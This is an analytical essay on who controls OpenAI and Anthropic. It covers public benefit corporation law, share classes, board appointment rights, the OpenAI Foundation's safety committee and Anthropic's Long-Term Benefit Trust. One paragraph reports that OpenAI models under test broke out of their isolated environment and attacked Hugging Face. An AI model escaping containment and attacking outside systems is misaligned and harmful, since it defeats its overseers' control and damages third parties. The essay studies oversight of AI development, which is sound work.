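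Susan Mac Cormac, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told the Financial Times that a PBC's board can, and in many cases must, reject a higher bid if it believes the buyer won't maintain the public benefit. Section 365 clearly allows a board to reject such a bid. It is harder to read the section as requiring rejection, because a board that considers the risk to the public benefit and sells anyway has arguably done the balancing the section requires. Stockholders would be the ones entitled to challenge the sale, and most of them would be happy with the price.

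### Giving up PBC status

A company can also stop being a PBC, and this has been easier since 2020. The 2019 version of section 363 of the Delaware Code, *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. It also gave stockholders who opposed a conversion into a PBC the right to have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out.

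The 2020 amendments removed these rules. Under Delaware's general procedure for changing a certificate, which now applies, the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it, unless the certificate sets a higher bar. This made it easier for companies to become PBCs. Veeva Systems, a listed software company, did so in 2021. But it also weakened minority shareholders who want a company to remain a PBC. They used to be able to block an exit with just over a third of the votes, and now they need half.

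Anthropic's co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so outside investors can't end the company's PBC status over the founders' objection. If the board proposed ending that status and the certificate required only a simple majority, the founders could approve the change alone. Under the old two-thirds rule, they would have needed other stockholders to agree.

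An unlisted company can make the change without the public noticing, as xAI did. Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023. That November it filed in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's counterpart to a PBC (Peterson, *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*). Its stated purpose was "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder reported that Nevada law would require a yearly outside assessment and a published report, which is more than Delaware requires.

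xAI gave up the status in May 2024, about six months after that filing, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. The change was on record with Nevada's secretary of state, but xAI made no announcement. A year later, Fortune (2025) was still listing xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. The news came out in August 2025, when CNBC reported on the state records, in a story that MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarised.

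Mac Cormac had expected the sale of an AI company to show how a board judges whether a buyer will maintain the company's public benefit. The rocket company SpaceX later acquired xAI, but by then xAI no longer had a public benefit for its board to consider.

Anthropic could not do this as quietly now, because a listed company, unlike an unlisted Delaware one, has to send its stockholders a public document before they vote. Outsiders could read Anthropic's early certificates because Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, obtained copies from the state and shared them online.

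### Is permission to put the public first enough?

Supporters of the PBC form value it mainly as legal cover for directors, who can put safety ahead of profit without having to pretend that safety will be profitable. Investors seem to think that PBC status makes a difference. Ortutay reports that stockholders generally don't favour the form because it gives the board more power at their expense, and Axios suggested that it could lead some investors to value Anthropic's shares at a discount.

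The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* argues that measures of this kind protect directors from stockholder threats, such as lawsuits, activist campaigns and board elections, when the biggest threat to a private AI company's mission may come from other groups around it. OpenAI's restructuring partly supports this. SoftBank and Microsoft were investors, but they did not need to sue or win a board election to press for the restructuring, because OpenAI needed SoftBank's money and Microsoft's consent. Their leverage came from contracts, and PBC status does not limit that kind of leverage.

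Critics also object that the form allows directors to serve the public but does not require them to. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of the form "ethics-washing". When Anthropic introduced its trust in 2023, it acknowledged that PBC status lets directors balance other interests but does not make them accountable to anyone other than stockholders.

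Lévesque compared OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary for-profit corporation, and concluded that all three resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest". If Google behaves much like the two PBCs, their legal form can't be making much difference. But the comparison covers only three companies, which compete for the same customers, so it can't show what a PBC would do under less competitive pressure. Outside researchers would also find little evidence when a board quietly decides against building something.

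Defenders of Delaware's law have a good argument against letting everyone enforce the duty. Some people would sue to stop a release, and others, such as patients waiting for a drug the model might help design, would sue to speed it up. Judges would end up deciding when to release AI models, which they aren't trained to do. But this argument doesn't justify a duty as weak as Delaware's. A company can write a stronger duty into its certificate by treating a failure to balance as bad faith or by requiring outside certification.

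Without such terms, whether a PBC pursues its public benefit depends almost entirely on who its directors are. Directors who care about that benefit can use PBC status to defend an expensive decision, but they face little legal risk if they ignore it. Anthropic's founders supplemented the PBC form with a trust that has the power to elect directors.

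## Who appoints the board at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group PBC, although it owned only 26% of the company after the restructuring in October 2025 and probably owns less today. Microsoft owned about 27% after the restructuring but can't appoint any directors.

### Appointing the board with a quarter of the shares

The Foundation's power comes from Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. (Anthropic uses the same name for shares that have no vote.) Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and every employee together have about three-quarters of the equity, but they couldn't elect one director even if they all voted together.

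OpenAI agreed to this arrangement with two state attorneys general who could have gone to court to block the restructuring. A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) contains the terms, along with extracts from the company's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives a shorter list of commitments.

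Both documents give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but neither describes its power to remove them as "sole". Other stockholders may therefore be able to vote out a director in some circumstances, though only the Foundation could appoint the replacement.

While the Foundation holds its Class N stock, the company also needs its written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines
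- change its stated public benefit
- sell or merge the company, or sell material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that votes in director elections, with some exceptions for a class called Class B
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder disproportionately.

Neither document gives Microsoft or any other investor a veto. Delaware law still gives stockholders a vote on some mergers and charter changes, and an investor may have further rights under a private contract. Microsoft had approval rights over major decisions in the old partnership, and the published terms don't show whether it kept any of them.

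Microsoft's accounts are consistent with a large stake in OpenAI that falls short of control. Microsoft records its holding under the equity method, according to om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). US accounting rules generally prescribe that method for investors that have significant influence over a company but don't control it.

### Smaller percentages after the 2026 funding rounds

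OpenAI sold a lot of new stock in 2026, which reduces each existing owner's percentage. In the round that closed at the end of March, investors committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That buys about 14% of the company. If OpenAI issued no other shares, the older stakes would shrink as follows once the new investors had paid in full.

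| Holder | Share in October 2025 | Estimated share after the March 2026 round | Appoints directors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% | Yes, all of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | 23%, plus anything it bought in the round | No |
| Employees and other earlier investors | About 47% | 40% | No |
| Buyers in the March round | – | 14%, of which Amazon 6% | No |

The Information pointed out that much of the money was promised but not yet paid. Amazon paid $15 billion of its $50 billion at first, and SoftBank was to pay its $30 billion in three parts by October. The staggered payments may explain why Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27% at the end of March.

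Parameter reported that a leaked ownership table put the Foundation's stake at 25.8%, which would have made it worth about $220 billion. That looks too high, because in February OpenAI valued the stake at "over $180 billion", closer to the $190 billion that a 22% stake would be worth.

Deutscher reported that the private round of November 2026 could reach $20 billion. That would reduce the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes by less than half a percentage point each. At the round's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's stake would be worth roughly $270 billion. But the size of its stake doesn't affect who appoints the board. The Foundation could fall to 5% and keep that right, as long as it kept its Class N stock.

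### What the attorneys general required

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own. Both could act to protect the public's interests, which the law on public benefit corporations doesn't let members of the public do themselves. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit is "all of humanity", so Jennings was in effect negotiating for everyone.

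The most important condition is that, on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. When deciding whether to delay a model for safety reasons, they must therefore ignore the lost revenue, which an ordinary PBC board would have to weigh. Under OpenAI's first proposal, Not For Private Gain notes, directors would at best have balanced the mission against stockholders' interests.

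The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, which OpenAI hasn't publicly explained. Releasing a model with alarming test results surely counts, but it is less clear whether the rule covers a decision to train the next model faster or to sign a contract with the Pentagon.

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions. OpenAI has to show this contract to California's attorney general but has not published it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives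 the same information as its directors.

The committee has used its powers. In a September review of OpenAI's compliance, Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Kolter's testimony from the May trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Kolter said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had also held up other models, and that there had been no pushback. But OpenAI has released few details, so it's hard to tell whether the committee has ever cost the company much money.

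A veto over releases can also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests didn't need to stop. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it could have intervened if it had known. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

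The attorneys general have some power to enforce the deal. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in its Class N rights. California can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court hears any disputes under the memorandum.

However, notice doesn't give either attorney general a veto. One who objected would have to persuade a judge, and both offices reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors might take less interest in OpenAI.

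### One group of people on two boards

The arrangement's biggest weakness is that the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. As of September 2026, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. These directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public when they act for the Foundation, but when they act for the company they have to balance the mission with stockholders' interests on everything except safety and security. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on the difference between these duties.

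The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring a second Foundation-only director within a year, by late October 2026. California's version refers to a "current" director, so someone already on both boards would apparently have to leave the company's board. By early September, OpenAI had not named anyone and had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. A second Foundation-only director would give Kolter an ally but leave the majority unchanged.

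Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the Foundation's control is "illusory", but he went too far when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit company. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, though it soon took him back, and Kolter has since testified about the delayed models. Still, neither case shows that the present directors would resist the company for long.

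The Foundation also has few people to oversee the company. Not For Private Gain found no staff dedicated to that work, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation at trial as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If that is how the directors divide the work, the committee gets most of its information about the company from the company itself.

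The Foundation also has money at stake. At the November valuation, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $27 billion that it could otherwise spend on medical research and its other causes. A director might sincerely believe that a release would serve humanity because of the grants it would pay for. The safety condition appears to rule out that reasoning because it excludes the financial interests of all stockholders, including the Foundation, but a director's reasoning is hard to check.

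### Microsoft's seat in the boardroom

When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Altman returned within days, and at the end of the month OpenAI announced that Microsoft would join its new board as an observer. Microsoft held that role for about seven months and could attend board meetings but not vote.

An observer usually hears about a decision before it takes effect, a protection Microsoft had lacked. The protection was incomplete, because directors can generally settle a matter among themselves beforehand or ask an observer to leave the room.

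Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that it no longer needed the role. It probably also left because competition regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain were looking into the partnership, and a boardroom seat was awkward for a company that denied having control. Apple had reportedly been about to take a similar seat but didn't. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead, so Microsoft may have lost little access to information.

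The conditions of 2025 don't provide for an investor to observe the company's board. They give that right to Kolter, on the Foundation's behalf.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk donated to OpenAI when it was only a charity. In his lawsuit he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of enriching themselves with the charity's assets. He also sued Microsoft for aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, The American Bazaar reported. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

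Aiding and abetting a breach generally requires knowing about it and giving substantial help, so Musk could not win against Microsoft just by showing that it had made money from the conversion. The evidence of Microsoft's approval rights and of its engineers inside OpenAI showed that it could help or obstruct the change, but did not by itself establish that it knew of any wrongdoing.

The jury did not answer that question. In May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, it found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict form dealt only with the statute of limitations, according to The Decoder (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld the verdict and said that substantial evidence supported it.

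Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* predicted that he would challenge the jury's findings on timing. If he won that challenge, there would probably be another trial, since no jury has considered whether OpenAI or Microsoft did anything wrong. OpenAI's structure stands for now, but the verdict doesn't stop the attorneys general, who weren't parties to the case, from enforcing their own conditions.

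### What a stock market listing could change

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A confidential filing lets the US securities regulator review a draft before it becomes public, but the company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. OpenAI had not done so by early December. In September Altman told Fortune that the company wouldn't rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the listing had moved to the first half of 2027. OpenAI had also lowered its target valuation for the current private round from at least $1.4 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected.

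A public filing would require OpenAI to disclose its certificate of incorporation, its largest stockholders and its most important contracts, though it could redact parts of the contracts. Outsiders could then see who else can remove a director, and perhaps whether Microsoft kept any of its approval rights.

The listing doesn't have to weaken the Foundation, because people who bought shares on an exchange could not appoint directors unless the Foundation gave up its sole right to do so. Stock exchanges usually require a majority of independent directors but exempt companies with a single controlling stockholder. OpenAI would probably qualify for the exemption, but the California memorandum requires an independent majority anyway. However, the company's board decides who counts as independent, and Not For Private Gain argues that most directors have business ties that could affect their judgment.

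OpenAI will face pressure to complete the listing. Bloomberg reported that Amazon has made $35 billion of its investment conditional on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. If new investors asked OpenAI to reduce the Foundation's powers, a refusal could delay the listing and Amazon's payment. The request would go to a board made up almost entirely of the company's directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's appointment rights and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

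### Stopping a model that every investor wants released

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that its staff consider AGI. The model passes the company's risk thresholds, a rival is a few weeks behind, and every investor wants it released. Kolter's committee believes the tests missed something and tells OpenAI to hold the model back indefinitely.

The formal rules favour the committee. Investors can't appoint directors who would overrule it, and the company's directors aren't allowed to consider the lost revenue. If the chief executive released the model anyway, the Foundation could replace the company's board, and the new board could replace the chief executive. Investors with at least 2% of the shares could sue, but they would have to argue that the halt wasn't really about safety, because their financial interests don't count in safety decisions.

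The committee's difficulties would begin with the Foundation's own board, since a board can usually change a committee's members or narrow its powers. The memorandum requires the Foundation to warn California before any material change to this committee's authority, but it doesn't require California's consent, and it requires no warning for a change of members. Nearly everyone who would vote on such a change also sits on the board of the company that wants to sell the model. Investors would therefore only have to persuade most of the Foundation's directors that waiting was the greater risk, perhaps because the rival was less careful or because OpenAI would run short of money.

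The two delays that Kolter described suggest that OpenAI's executives will accept a delay, but they might react differently to an indefinite halt on the company's most valuable product yet. In 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, then reversed the decision within a week when staff and investors objected. Most of today's Foundation directors have closer ties to the company than those directors had.

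Even if the directors kept the halt in place, it would cover only OpenAI's own releases. Microsoft has its own licence to OpenAI's models, and the terms of that licence determine whether Microsoft would have to stop too.

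## Who appoints the board at Anthropic

Two bodies choose Anthropic's seven directors, and no outside investor belongs to either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four. A company owned by the seven co-founders chooses the other three. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic's stock but have no vote on any director.

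The trustees don't sit on the board, so Anthropic avoids the overlap that weakens the OpenAI Foundation. However, they share the choice of directors with the people who run the company. If the trustees ever clash with anyone over a powerful model, it is more likely to be the founders than Amazon or Google.

### Five classes of stock

According to Anthropic (2026), public investors bought 1.127 billion of its shares at $83 each in November 2026, for a total of about $93.5 billion. All were Class A shares, one of five classes described in its prospectus.

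| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all Class A shares |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
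| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

The general vote covers the three directors the Trust doesn't choose and most other questions that go to stockholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the powers of Class F and Class T together, because they apply to different votes. The founders' 50.1% doesn't count in elections for the Trust's four seats.

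The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out that the founders would have had few votes after the listing without Class F. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, Lichtenberg reports. At the listing price, that is roughly 1.3% of the company per founder, or 9% for all seven. The Class F share gives them a majority that Anthropic can't dilute by issuing more stock, and a founder can give away 98% of their own shares and still help decide how to vote the Class F share. Anthropic justifies this by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report.

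The Trust makes Anthropic unusual, but founder control of this sort is common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

### What a large shareholding buys

Amazon and Google hold 28% of Anthropic's stock as Class N, Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds about another 5%, and other business partners hold some too, so Class A makes up at most about two-thirds of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Anthropic expected before the listing, a pension fund that owned 10% of all Class A shares would have a stake worth roughly $90 billion to $100 billion, about as much as the public bought in the entire offering.

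For that money the fund gets 10% of 49.9%, or 4.99% of the general vote. It can't elect a director. Even if every other Class A holder outside the founders' circle voted with it, the founders would still win with their Class F shares alone.

| Holder | Share of the company | Share of the general vote | Directors it can elect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | Four |
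| Co-founders, if they vote together | About 9% | About 57% | Three |
| Fund with 10% of Class A | 6% to 7% | 4.99% | None |
| Amazon | 14.6% | None | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None | None |

The percentages for Amazon and Google come from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which took them from the final prospectus. They leave out the extra shares the underwriters bought, which reduce both stakes slightly. The founders' 57% is an estimate that adds the votes of their own Class A shares to the 50.1%. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, which have given him proxies they can't revoke.

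The fund's votes would matter more if a majority of the founders couldn't agree on how to vote the Class F share, because its votes would then generally be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The fund's 10% of Class A would then determine 10% of the whole general vote, and a majority of Class A holders could fill the three seats. While all seven founders remain in the LLC, any four can prevent this by agreeing on how to vote.

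Amazon's stake was worth about $220 billion at the listing valuation and Google's about $200 billion. Their Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares only when the holder sells or transfers them to someone unaffiliated with it, so neither company can gain votes from them by waiting. If Amazon sold its whole stake to outside funds, those funds would have about 9% of the general vote. This would reduce the voting share of other Class A holders, because Class A as a whole cannot have more than 49.9% of the vote while Class F exists.

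Even if all of Amazon's and Google's stock were Class A, they would have only about 15% of the general vote between them, and the founders would still outvote them. Their lack of votes would matter far more if the founders didn't have their special share. With Class A stock, Amazon and Google would then control about 30% of the vote for three directors, which is often enough to swing a contested election because many small shareholders don't vote.

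Delaware law also gives Class N some protection, because a class of stock generally gets its own vote on a change to the certificate of incorporation that would harm that class's rights in particular. Amazon and Google almost certainly own most of the Class N stock outside Anthropic's own fund, so together they could probably block a change that singled out Class N. They couldn't use this right to choose a director or influence a model release.

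Alongside the public offering, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of stock privately, all of it Class N. Several also have supply and financing contracts with Anthropic, which give them rights their shares don't.

### Amazon's 12% limit and Google's 15% limit

Amazon's 14.6% stake seems to conflict with the 12% cap that Rijo found in one of the contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus. Google's 13.4% stake is below its reported limit of 15%.

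Amazon may not have broken its contract. The prospectus figure is a percentage of existing stock, while ownership limits often also count stock that a company has promised but not yet issued, such as employee awards. If the promised stock equalled about 22% of the existing stock, including it would bring Amazon's stake to 12%. That is a lot of promised stock, but possible for a company that pays its staff heavily in shares.

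The limit may instead restrict new purchases without making Amazon sell what it already has, or it may cover only the stock Amazon can receive under one agreement. Part of Amazon's stake came from notes (a kind of loan) that turned into shares when Anthropic listed. Having already reached its limit could also explain why Amazon sat out the private sale, but it may not have wanted to pay the listing price.

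Zinner reports that Google still has $10 billion of conditional financing to provide. If Google used all of it to buy stock at the listing price, its stake would rise by about 0.7 percentage points to just over 14%.

These limits mostly restrict how much of Anthropic's profits each company can claim. As long as Amazon and Google hold Class N, raising either limit to 30% wouldn't give either company a board seat.

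### How the Trust got its majority

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which was due to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic worked with outside lawyers to redesign the committee, which became the Trust. Anthropic called the Trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

Morley and colleagues, the outside lawyers, described a board of five on which the Trust would elect one director, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. The Trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic argued for the gradual increase because a young company works better with fewer people to consult, and outside checks matter more as its products affect more people.

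In the same 2023 funding round, Anthropic created a board seat for a director elected by the investors in that round and later ones. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Yasmin Razavi held what seems to be this seat in early October 2026. Under earlier versions of the certificate, certain decisions listed in a private agreement needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so the Trust's four could not have made those decisions alone if the investors' director objected.

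By September 2026 the certificate no longer contained that rule. The listing then removed the investors' right to their own director, which was their only guaranteed place on the board, although Anthropic's early backers had become much richer on paper. The general vote now fills all three seats outside the Trust's control, so the founders can decide who takes the seat that investors used to fill.

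The Trust was slow to use its powers. Its first appointee to the board, Jay Kreps, joined in 2024. The Trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026, and its appointees became a majority in April, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Kreps, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Kreps resigned in May, which loops attributes to a probable conflict of interest, and his seat was still empty in early October. The Trust's appointees therefore held a majority for only about a month, then fell to three of the six directors.

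The empty seat mattered because the certificate in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tied vote, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had voted to hold back a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided.

The trustees may not be free to fill all four seats as they choose. Zinner notes that one seat carries an additional approval requirement. Loops had already suspected, from the certificate's references to an unpublished voting agreement, that the Trust had promised to choose some directors in a particular way. Anyone who can reject candidates for the seat that requires additional approval could leave the Trust one director short of a majority.

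### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. The original five were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust
- Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity
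- Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, a charity.

Only Shah remains. The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment shortly before the listing. The fifth seat was vacant. Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, in January, but he was no longer a trustee by October.

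Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed indefinitely. A majority of those in office can appoint a new one. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments, according to Morley and colleagues, and give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, according to Zinner. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, explains that Nasdaq lets an executive sit on the committee because the Trust controls most of the board.

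These arrangements let the founders make their case before each new trustee is appointed, but they don't give management a veto. Investors have no comparable right to make their case. A trustee who wants another term needs the support of the other trustees, not the company.

Mowshowitz objects instead that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The membership supports his view. Christiano had spent years on the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and none of the four trustees in October had a comparable background. Bernanke has experience with crises and Stubbs has advised the US government on national security, so they may be good at judging people and evidence. But if Anthropic's researchers disagreed about whether a model was deceiving its testers, the trustees would have to rely on other people's explanations.

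### What the trustees can do about a model

Anthropic's trustees can't order the company not to release a model they consider dangerous. Popular AI reports that the company's prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board and, if that fails, replace their four directors with people who would vote against the release. Those directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

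OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself, and OpenAI's directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. Anthropic's trustees must ensure that the company balances those interests with its mission, so a trustee who wanted to stop a valuable model would have to consider the cost to stockholders.

Outsiders have sometimes described the Trust as more powerful than this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust can block important decisions. Loops, who read the certificate in force before the listing, found only a right to advance notice of certain actions. The trustees could then try to prevent those actions through the directors they elect.

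One of those actions is the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, the term most directly relevant to AGI. Anthropic would have to notify the trustees before handing the weights of such a model to Amazon or Google. That notice could prevent an irreversible mistake, but only if it came early enough for the trustees to act and their directors had the votes to stop the transfer.

Trustees also have a broad right to request, on their own initiative, any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid work whose cost is clearly out of proportion to its value.

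In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the Trust to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and concentrate on extreme events. Its example was giving executives reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than rush to be first. The Trust would do that mainly through the directors it appoints and the questions they ask. Narasimhan and Liddell, both Trust appointees, made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

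### Who can overrule the Trust

A body that chooses its own members and controls most of a board is hard to correct if it goes wrong. Anthropic's lawyers therefore included ways to change it. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to a change.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the Trust has the power to elect a majority of the board.
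3. A large enough supermajority of stockholders agrees, whatever the trustees think.

The option of a deal between trustees and directors should have ended in February 2026, when the Trust gained the right to elect its fourth director. The real override is the supermajority route, which the lawyers called a failsafe. They said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful and Anthropic gained experience with the Trust, but they did not publish the percentages.

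The override does not appear in the certificate that Anthropic adopted in September 2026. Loops found that turning Class T into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes, and concluded that any means of bypassing the trustees must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic kept that agreement private until 26 October, when it filed its trust and founder agreements with the prospectus.

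Critics had good reason to be suspicious during those years of secrecy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Amazon and Google already owned large stakes in the company. If they and a few venture capital funds could reach the supermajority, the Trust would have power only as long as investors allowed it.

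Whether this criticism still holds depends on which shares count towards the supermajority. If the supermajority is a share of the general vote, outside investors can no longer reach it on their own, because the founders hold at least 50.1% of that vote. Amazon and Google have no general votes to contribute.

If all stock with a claim on profits counted equally, Amazon and Google would have 28%. If a change required three-quarters of the stock, for example, they would need the holders of another 47%, or nearly two-thirds of the remaining stock, to join them. They could block a change by themselves, because the other holders would have only 72%. So on either count Amazon and Google can't abolish the Trust by themselves, and on the first count they can't do it even with the support of every other outside investor.

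Investors can also put pressure on the trustees through the courts. As of 2023, the trust agreement let groups of stockholders sue to enforce the Trust if they had owned enough of the company's equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues wrote of "equity" rather than votes, so Amazon and Google may qualify. Because the trustees must look after stockholders' financial interests as well as the mission, such investors could claim that the trustees had neglected profit. They might well lose, but the trustees may still want to avoid litigation because they serve only one-year terms.

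After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz made a newer criticism, that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Class E seems to exist to give the employees this role. It carries no claim on profits, and its holders can vote only on a few specified matters, which Popular AI describes as protections. The founders own none of it, so they can't give the employees' consent themselves.

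This criticism is more serious than the one about investors, because the founders and employees are most likely to disagree with the trustees about a release. They will have built the model, and most will probably believe it is safe. They also own a great deal of stock. If the trustees replaced four directors to stop a launch, the founders could ask the staff to support an override.

OpenAI's experience suggests how Anthropic's staff might respond. After staff and investors forced OpenAI's board to take Sam Altman back in 2023, most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, compares that crisis with Anthropic's arrangements and asks who could say no. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote on Altman's return and won by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees would have a legal route to a similar result without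 threats.

There is a reasonable defence of giving employees this role. They know more about the models than public shareholders do, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission. Requiring their consent also protects the Trust from the founders. If Dario Amodei wanted to remove the trustees for a bad reason, he would have to persuade many employees who could read the test results for themselves.

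But employees aren't independent of the founders, who decide whom to hire and promote. Rijo reports that Class E stock disappears if its holder goes to work for a rival. This rule makes sense as a way to keep competitors out of Anthropic's decisions, but it also means that an engineer who resigned in protest and joined OpenAI couldn't vote on an override, which would be left to those who had stayed.

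The Trust therefore seems well protected against investors but much less protected against Anthropic's staff. It could still win a dispute if the staff were divided or shared the trustees' fears, but it would probably lose if nearly everyone at Anthropic thought the trustees were wrong, and the trustees would know that in advance.

### When the founders leave

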